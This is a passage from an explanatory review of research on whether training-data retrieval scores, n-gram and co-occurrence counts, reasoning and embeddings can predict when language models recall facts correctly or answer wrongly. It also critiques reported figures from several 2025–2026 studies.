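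A nearest-passage score misses such knowledge because it compares the question with one passage at a time. For "What language does Mike speak?", the closest passage might be the one about where Mike lives or the one about John's Japanese, and neither answers the question alone. Averaging the similarities of the top three passages wouldn't help, because an average doesn't show whether the passages support an answer together. *NanoKnow*'s procedure would also label the question unsupported. It would find the word "Japanese" in the passage about John, but the judge should reject that passage because it is about someone else.

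This kind of inference can also produce errors. Mike may have moved to Japan last month and speak only English, but the model would still have learned to answer "Japanese". In a real corpus, it is hard to tell inference from a lucky guess or a supporting passage that the search missed. Any of these might explain some of the facts that Sindlinger and colleagues' second model got right without the supporting sentences.

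### What reasoning before answering changes

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which helps with simple factual questions that require no steps as well as with mathematics. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, sampling up to 100 answers per question and counting the questions each model got right at least once. Reasoning raised this number for every model and question set, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions labeled as complex did not clearly benefit more than simple ones.

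Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On a corrected subset of SimpleQA, accuracy was 20.6% without reasoning and 26.2% with this filler. Including the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. But the benefit stopped growing at about 2,000 tokens, and the filler never matched real reasoning in the tests with many sampled answers.

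The facts a model recalls while reasoning also help. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini gave a wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave it the list without the tenth king, and it still answered correctly. Filler text of the same length did not help. So a question can become easier once the model has produced related text, even when the training corpus and the question's retrieval score stay the same.

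False facts in the reasoning can lead the model to a wrong answer. On the SimpleQA subset, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every checked fact was correct and 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. The gap was smaller but still there.

Reasoning mostly helps models recall facts they have already stored. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models built for reasoning had stored but could not otherwise recall. For facts that seemed not to be stored, the figure was only 5–20%. The models may have inferred some of these from other facts, or the storage test may have missed them. Reasoning also narrowed GPT-5's gap between forward and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2.

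*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, and concluded that their default reasoning was not their best for recalling facts. Training that rewards correct answers can improve this reasoning. Anyone using a cutoff for the retrieval score would therefore have to reset it whenever a developer changes how the model reasons, even if the pretraining text is the same.

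## Can a training-data score warn that an answer is wrong?

A search of a model's training text could warn that an answer may be wrong if answers with little support in that text are wrong more often. A system could then decline to answer or look the answer up. The search can't guarantee that an answer is right, because a model can train on a fact many times and still get it wrong.

A training-data score is useful as a warning only if it catches errors that the model's own confidence misses. In the GPT-4o study, adding the retrieval score to confidence barely improved predictions of when the model would abstain, but predicting errors is a different task. Most of the evidence on errors comes from counts rather than cosine similarity. Scores that use only the question have improved error prediction little beyond confidence alone, and scores that also use the model's answer have improved it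 more.

### Counting the words of the question

In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested two RedPajama-INCITE models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, whose 1.3 trillion tokens of training text are public. For each question, they counted how often each of its n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) occurs in the training text and averaged the counts.

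One common phrase can dominate such an average. For a question about who wrote the *Communist Manifesto*, published on February 21, 1848, the researchers list the counts of five 3-grams. "Manifesto", which counts as a 3-gram because the model splits it into three tokens, occurs about 1.6 million times, and "21, 1848" occurs about 4,600 times. "Manifesto" therefore makes up 94% of the total for the five, although the word alone isn't enough to identify who wrote the work.

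On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which the models answered without documents, question counts had an AUROC of about 0.6. On CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage, question counts had no measurable relationship with accuracy. The model's probability for its own answer was a better predictor on all three.

The researchers then trained small decision trees, which classify answers by applying up to three cutoffs in a row. Half of the answers were right and half wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. These are the accuracies for the larger model, with the standard deviation over five random splits of the data:

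| Questions | Confidence, single cutoff | Confidence, tree | Confidence and counts, tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.762 ± 0.018 | 0.773 ± 0.026 | 0.781 ± 0.026 |
| NQ-Open | 0.642 ± 0.126 | 0.588 ± 0.076 | 0.727 ± 0.057 |
| CoQA | 0.697 ± 0.012 | 0.712 ± 0.012 | 0.728 ± 0.010 |

The gain on TriviaQA is much smaller than the variation between splits. On NQ-Open, adding counts to the tree raised accuracy from 0.588 to 0.727, but the tree without counts was a poor baseline, since a single confidence cutoff scored 0.642. The test sets were also tiny. Nearly all the published NQ-Open accuracies are consistent with averages over five test sets of 33 questions each. If so, the gain over the single cutoff is about three questions per set.

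The researchers also marked the answers more leniently, which reduced the variation. On NQ-Open, the single confidence cutoff then scored 0.509, no better than guessing, while the tree with counts scored 0.610. The tree therefore probably did help there, but the counts may not explain all of the improvement, because the tree also used the probability that the model gave to the question's own words.

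Some of what the counts detected was unrelated to what the model knew. In one tree for NQ-Open, a score computed from token pairs identified outputs in which the model only repeated the label that introduces each question in the prompt, instead of answering. A simple filter could catch these outputs without searching any training text.

Exact counts also miss paraphrases. In the NQ-Open questions, 44.4% of the 5-grams and 21.1% of the 4-grams never occur in the training text. Many of these are ordinary phrases, so a count of zero is weak evidence that the training text doesn't cover the subject.

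### Why very common answers are often wrong

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often the models' answers occur in the training text. Up to a point, more frequent answers were more likely to be right, but the most frequent ones were often wrong. They suggest that very frequent outputs tend to be stock phrases or memorized patterns, which may not answer the question, while less frequent ones tend to be real names.

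Even among real names, the more frequent one can be the wrong answer. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six models who directed certain films, who performed certain songs and where certain basketball players were born. They measured a person or place's popularity by the number of languages in which it has a Wikipedia page. In about 40–70% of ChatGPT's errors, the wrong answer was more popular than the right one. In 20–40%, the wrong answer appeared with the question's subject in Wikipedia articles more often than the right one did, as a film's producer might appear with the film more often than its director.

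ChatGPT did worst on the questions about basketball players, and it often answered them with the same well-known cities. Only 13% of its wrong answers to those questions were distinct, compared with about 80% for films and songs.

The models also tended to be more confident in a wrong answer when more text mentioned it together with the subject of the question. For ChatGPT's errors about songs, confidence had a correlation of 0.656 with the number of Wikipedia articles that named both the song and the wrong performer, controlling for the popularity of each. For basketball, the correlation was only 0.040. A score that rises with the amount of text can therefore be high for the same wrong answers that the model is confident in.

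### Counting the question and the answer together

Document counts predict accuracy well, but they normally require the correct answer. To judge an answer that a model has already given, a system can use that answer in the count instead. Ni and colleagues counted the Wikipedia articles that name both the question's subject and the model's answer. They trained a small neural network to combine this count with confidence, and tested how often it correctly classified answers as right or wrong:

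| Information used | Answers classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 77.1% |
| Confidence and popularity of the question's subject | 77.9% |
| Confidence and popularity of the model's answer | 78.7% |
| Confidence and articles naming both | 82.6% |
| Confidence and all three | 83.7% |

Adding the article count also raised the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877. A network of the same design that used only confidence showed no such gain, so the improvement came from the count. The gain was smaller, from 0.828 to 0.845, when the researchers trained the network on one type of question and tested it on another.

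The popularity of the question's subject added less than one percentage point. Like popularity, a retrieval score depends only on the question, but it can differ between questions about the same subject, so it might add more.

For basketball, the article count raised the share of correct classifications only from 68.7% to 69.9%. Few articles name both a player and his birthplace, so right and wrong answers had similarly low counts.

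*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that makes such counts while a model writes. A small program extracts each factual claim and checks whether the two names in it occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in OLMo 2's training text. If they never do, the system searches Wikipedia and has the model rewrite the sentence. It also searches before the model starts writing if the names in the question are rare.

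One question was to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The model's draft answer was Anna Żuławski, a name that never appears near that of the director, Xawery Żuławski, in the training text. The system searched for information about his mother, and the model then correctly answered Małgorzata Braunek.

On a set of questions that each combine several facts, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 got 20.1% right without searching and 32.7% with this system. The best competing system, which used the model's internal states to decide when to search, got 25.3%. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points without the check on the model's claims and by 2.5 points without the check on the question.

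These figures measure the warning and the search that follows it together. To examine the warning alone, Min and colleagues looked at false sentences in the model's wrong answers. The count flagged 52% of them on one question set and 47% on another. In most of the sentences it missed, the two names occur together, but the model stated the wrong relationship between them. So although a count of zero is a useful warning, a higher count gives little assurance that the answer is right.

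An extra check for the whole claim as an exact phrase raised detection to 81% and 77%, but increased the number of searches by 39–51%. The researchers sampled only wrong answers, so the figures don't measure how many true sentences these checks would flag. Many true claims never occur in the exact words a model uses.

### Ranking answers and giving a probability

A score that ranks answers well can tell a reviewer which ones to check first, but only a calibrated score gives the chance that an answer is wrong. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers group answers with similar confidence and calculate:

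ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

If a model gives every answer 70% confidence and 70% of the answers are right, its ECE is a perfect zero. But its AUROC is only 0.5, because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The results from Ni and colleagues show the two improving separately:

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
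| Raw confidence | 0.356 | 0.839 |
| Recalibrated confidence | 0.052 | 0.840 |
| Recalibrated confidence with article count | 0.050 | 0.877 |

The researchers used answers they had already marked to convert confidence into realistic probabilities. This recalibration barely changed the ranking. Adding the article count improved the ranking but had little effect on calibration.

The ranking also carried over to new types of question better than the probabilities did. On a type of question it had not trained on, the combined method still had an AUROC of 0.845, but its ECE was 0.147. A system calibrated on films could therefore rank answers about basketball players usefully but give the wrong chance of error for each one.

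### Refusing when no passage is good enough

Kusuma and colleagues built a test and a system for refusing questions. The test, TIP-TriviaQA, uses the searches of Pythia's training text described earlier. A question counts as answerable if a language model judges that one of the retrieved documents contains the answer. On a sample of documents, the model's judgments matched people's 82.8% of the time, while people agreed with one another 89.5% of the time.

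The researchers compared these labels with an earlier test based only on a model's behavior. Under that test, a question counts as unanswerable for a model unless the model gets it right every time. Of the questions classed as unanswerable this way, 94.7% had an answer in Pythia's training text. The researchers concluded that the behavioral test misclassifies inconsistency as a lack of knowledge.

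But in their test set, 10,672 of 11,266 questions are answerable, also 94.7%. If the comparison used that test set, picking questions at random would have given the same result. The figure shows that exposure is common among questions that Pythia fails, but not that Pythia could recall the answers. The labels measure exposure, although the researchers call them the model's "actual knowledge".

Their system, RETAIN, answers a question in three steps:

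1. An embedding search finds the ten closest passages in Pythia's training text.
2. A version of Pythia trained as a judge decides whether each passage is sufficient to answer the question. If none is, the system says "I don't know".
3. Another trained version of Pythia answers using the first sufficient passage.

The researchers scored it with two measures:

precision = right answers / all questions the system answered

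recall = right answers / all answerable questions

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. RETAIN had an F1 score of 58.6, while R-Tuning, the best of five methods without retrieval, scored 40.1. R-Tuning trains a model to label its answers as sure or unsure.

We can learn little about refusals from this gap, because unanswerable questions are too rare in the test set to affect the score much. R-Tuning's published precision and recall imply that it refused only about ten questions. If it had refused all 594 unanswerable questions and no others, its F1 would have risen only to 41.2.

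The same calculation shows that RETAIN refused about 1,950 questions. At most 594 of these were unanswerable, so at least 1,350 had an answer in the training text. The search may have failed to return the right passage, or the judge may have wrongly rejected it.

The researchers also tested the system with some of its parts removed:

| Parts used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia with a prompt only | 30.3 | 31.3 | 30.8 |
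| Search | 38.9 | 41.1 | 40.0 |
| Search and judge | 49.9 | 43.6 | 46.6 |
| Search and trained answerer | 24.1 | 16.7 | 19.7 |
| Search, judge and trained answerer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 58.6 |

Search alone raised F1 by 9 points, but the system still almost never refused to answer. Adding the judge raised F1 by nearly 7 more points. Recall rose too, which refusals alone could not have caused, so the judge must also have selected better passages. Without the judge, the trained answerer did worse than the untrained model because it had been trained to treat every passage as containing the answer.

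So the closest passage was often not good enough, and a judge that read the passages made them much more useful. But most of RETAIN's gain comes from letting Pythia read the answer, which improves its responses without measuring what it knew beforehand. With the same search and judge, the system would refuse exactly the same questions even if the answerer were a model that had never trained on these passages.

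Kusuma and colleagues argue that Pythia's confidence can't replace the judge, because its output probabilities were nearly the same for answerable and unanswerable questions. This shows that confidence is a poor guide to exposure. It could still predict errors well, since Pythia also gets many answerable questions wrong.

RETAIN also refused 87.6% of the questions in HoneSet, a collection of 930 questions that people can't answer either. Refusing them is much easier than spotting a false answer to an ordinary question, because no passage should contain their answers.

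### Fitting embeddings to one model

A retrieval score is the same for every model, though models differ in what they know. Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, tried to predict each model's results from embeddings. They say that embeddings "cannot be used directly" for this and must first be adapted to the model. Their method, PEEK, asks a model whether certain statements are true, such as "Kerala is the birth place of Sathaar", and marks its replies. It then learns a weight for each number in the embedding:

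prediction = w1 × e1 + w2 × e2 + ... + wd × ed

Here e1 to ed are the numbers in a statement's embedding and w1 to wd are the weights. A higher prediction means the model is more likely to judge the statement correctly. PEEK never searches the training text.

With Linq, one of the better embedding models, predictions for GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.82 on statements from the DBpedia database and 0.64 on those from the YAGO database. For GPT-4o-mini, the values were 0.85 and 0.83. Embeddings can therefore help predict a model's answers, but how much they help varies with the model and the facts.

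PEEK failed for Llama 3.3 70B, where every reported AUROC for the fitted embeddings was within about 0.02 of chance. The model accepted only about half of the statements, although all of them were true, and Sharma and colleagues compared predicting its replies to predicting a random number generator. But the replies were not entirely random, since the hidden states of a smaller Llama model predicted them with an AUROC of 0.67 on the DBpedia statements.

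In another experiment, the researchers predicted which facts in model-written biographies were correct. For ChatGPT, the AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.80 across six embedding models. This is closer to a real warning system, but they didn't compare the predictions with ChatGPT's own confidence, so we don't know how much the predictions add to it.

The fitted weights may also reflect types of fact more than individual facts. If a model is usually right about birthplaces and often wrong about which bands have worked together, embeddings can capture that difference easily. This would be useful for finding weak areas but much less useful for comparing two answers about birthplaces. Fitting also requires some of the model's answers, and not needing them is one of the retrieval score's main advantages.

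### Comparing an answer with its source

Similarity can also measure how close an answer is to the passage it came from. Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, tested this together with a model's confidence. Each of four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answered questions once from memory and once with retrieved passages. The similarity score was the cosine between the retrieval-based answer and its passages. Confidence was the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each token of its answer from memory:

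confidence = (p1 × p2 × ... × pn)^(1/n)

The researchers set pass marks in advance for two uses of these scores, and both uses failed.

To choose questions for further training, the program picked 32 for which the answer from memory had low confidence and disagreed with the retrieval-based answer, which was close to its passages. Training on them had to improve a model more than training on 32 random questions, but it didn't do so reliably for any of the four models. In a later test with Google's Gemma 2 9B, choosing by similarity alone met both targets, and choosing by confidence alone did worse than choosing at random. The differences were small, and similarity alone didn't meet both targets with the other models tested.

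The other use, tested with Llama 3.1 8B, was deciding whether to answer from memory, give the retrieval-based answer or decline. On scientific documents, always giving the retrieval-based answer was right 75.0% of the time, after the researchers fixed a faulty prompt. The program that chose among the options answered only 80% of the questions and got 64.8% of those right.

The second failure was due more to the test than to the scores. The researchers had generated the questions from the same passages that the search covered, so retrieval nearly always did better than memory. Depending on the model, only 5 to 14 of 2,860 questions had a right answer from memory and a wrong one from retrieval. Choosing perfectly between the two would therefore have raised accuracy by at most half a percentage point over always using retrieval.

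For answers from memory, confidence tended to be higher when the answer was correct (AUROC 0.65–0.81), but it was badly calibrated. In one set of results, average confidence was 0.648 and accuracy was 7.3%. Rescaling confidence would improve the calibration, but it couldn't have made either use work, because both depended only on the order of the scores.

Unlike question similarity, comparing an answer with its source takes the answer into account. But Lee and colleagues point out that a fluent misstatement of a passage also scores highly. For example, "Oasis played their last gig at the Boardwalk" would be very close to a passage about the band's first gig there.

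### Confident errors about famous subjects

A score can improve average results and still miss the errors that people are most likely to believe. In this invented example, a system sorts 1,000 answers by the amount of training text on the subject and by the model's confidence:

| Subject and confidence (invented numbers) | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Well covered, confident | 700 | 60 |
| Well covered, unsure | 20 | 20 |
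| Thinly covered, confident | 50 | 30 |
| Thinly covered, unsure | 30 | 90 |

Coverage alone has an AUROC of 0.75, which seems fairly good, and it catches some errors that confidence misses. If the system accepts every confident answer, 90 of 840 are wrong (10.7%). If it also requires good coverage, 60 of 760 are wrong (7.9%). The coverage requirement removes 30 errors but also rejects 50 right answers. The remaining 60 errors pass both tests, so the tests cannot distinguish them from the 700 right answers that also pass.

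Real models make errors of this kind. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports on multiple-choice questions whose options differ in popularity. Models were right 45% of the time when they chose an obscure name and 3% of the time when they chose a very popular one. Their average confidence stayed between about 0.54 and 0.59. When the right choice was "None of the above", they picked it only 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time. The drop to 3% probably depends on how the researchers chose the wrong options, so it isn't an estimate of how often models are wrong about famous people in ordinary use.

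Min and colleagues also suspect that models are overconfident on common subjects. One competing system, which searches when the model gives low probabilities to the words it generates, got 33.8% right on questions whose names occur 501 to 1,000 times in the training text, but only 27.8% on those whose names occur more than 5,000 times. Their own system, which checks the names in each claim, rose from 39.4% to 42.6%. These groups had only 71 and 108 questions, so the trends could be due to chance.

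Counting names is least useful for catching these errors, because famous names occur together in many contexts. A system would have to check whether a passage supports the exact claim, including the relationship between the names. Even this check would fail if the training text repeated a popular mistake, because many passages would then support the model's wrong answer.
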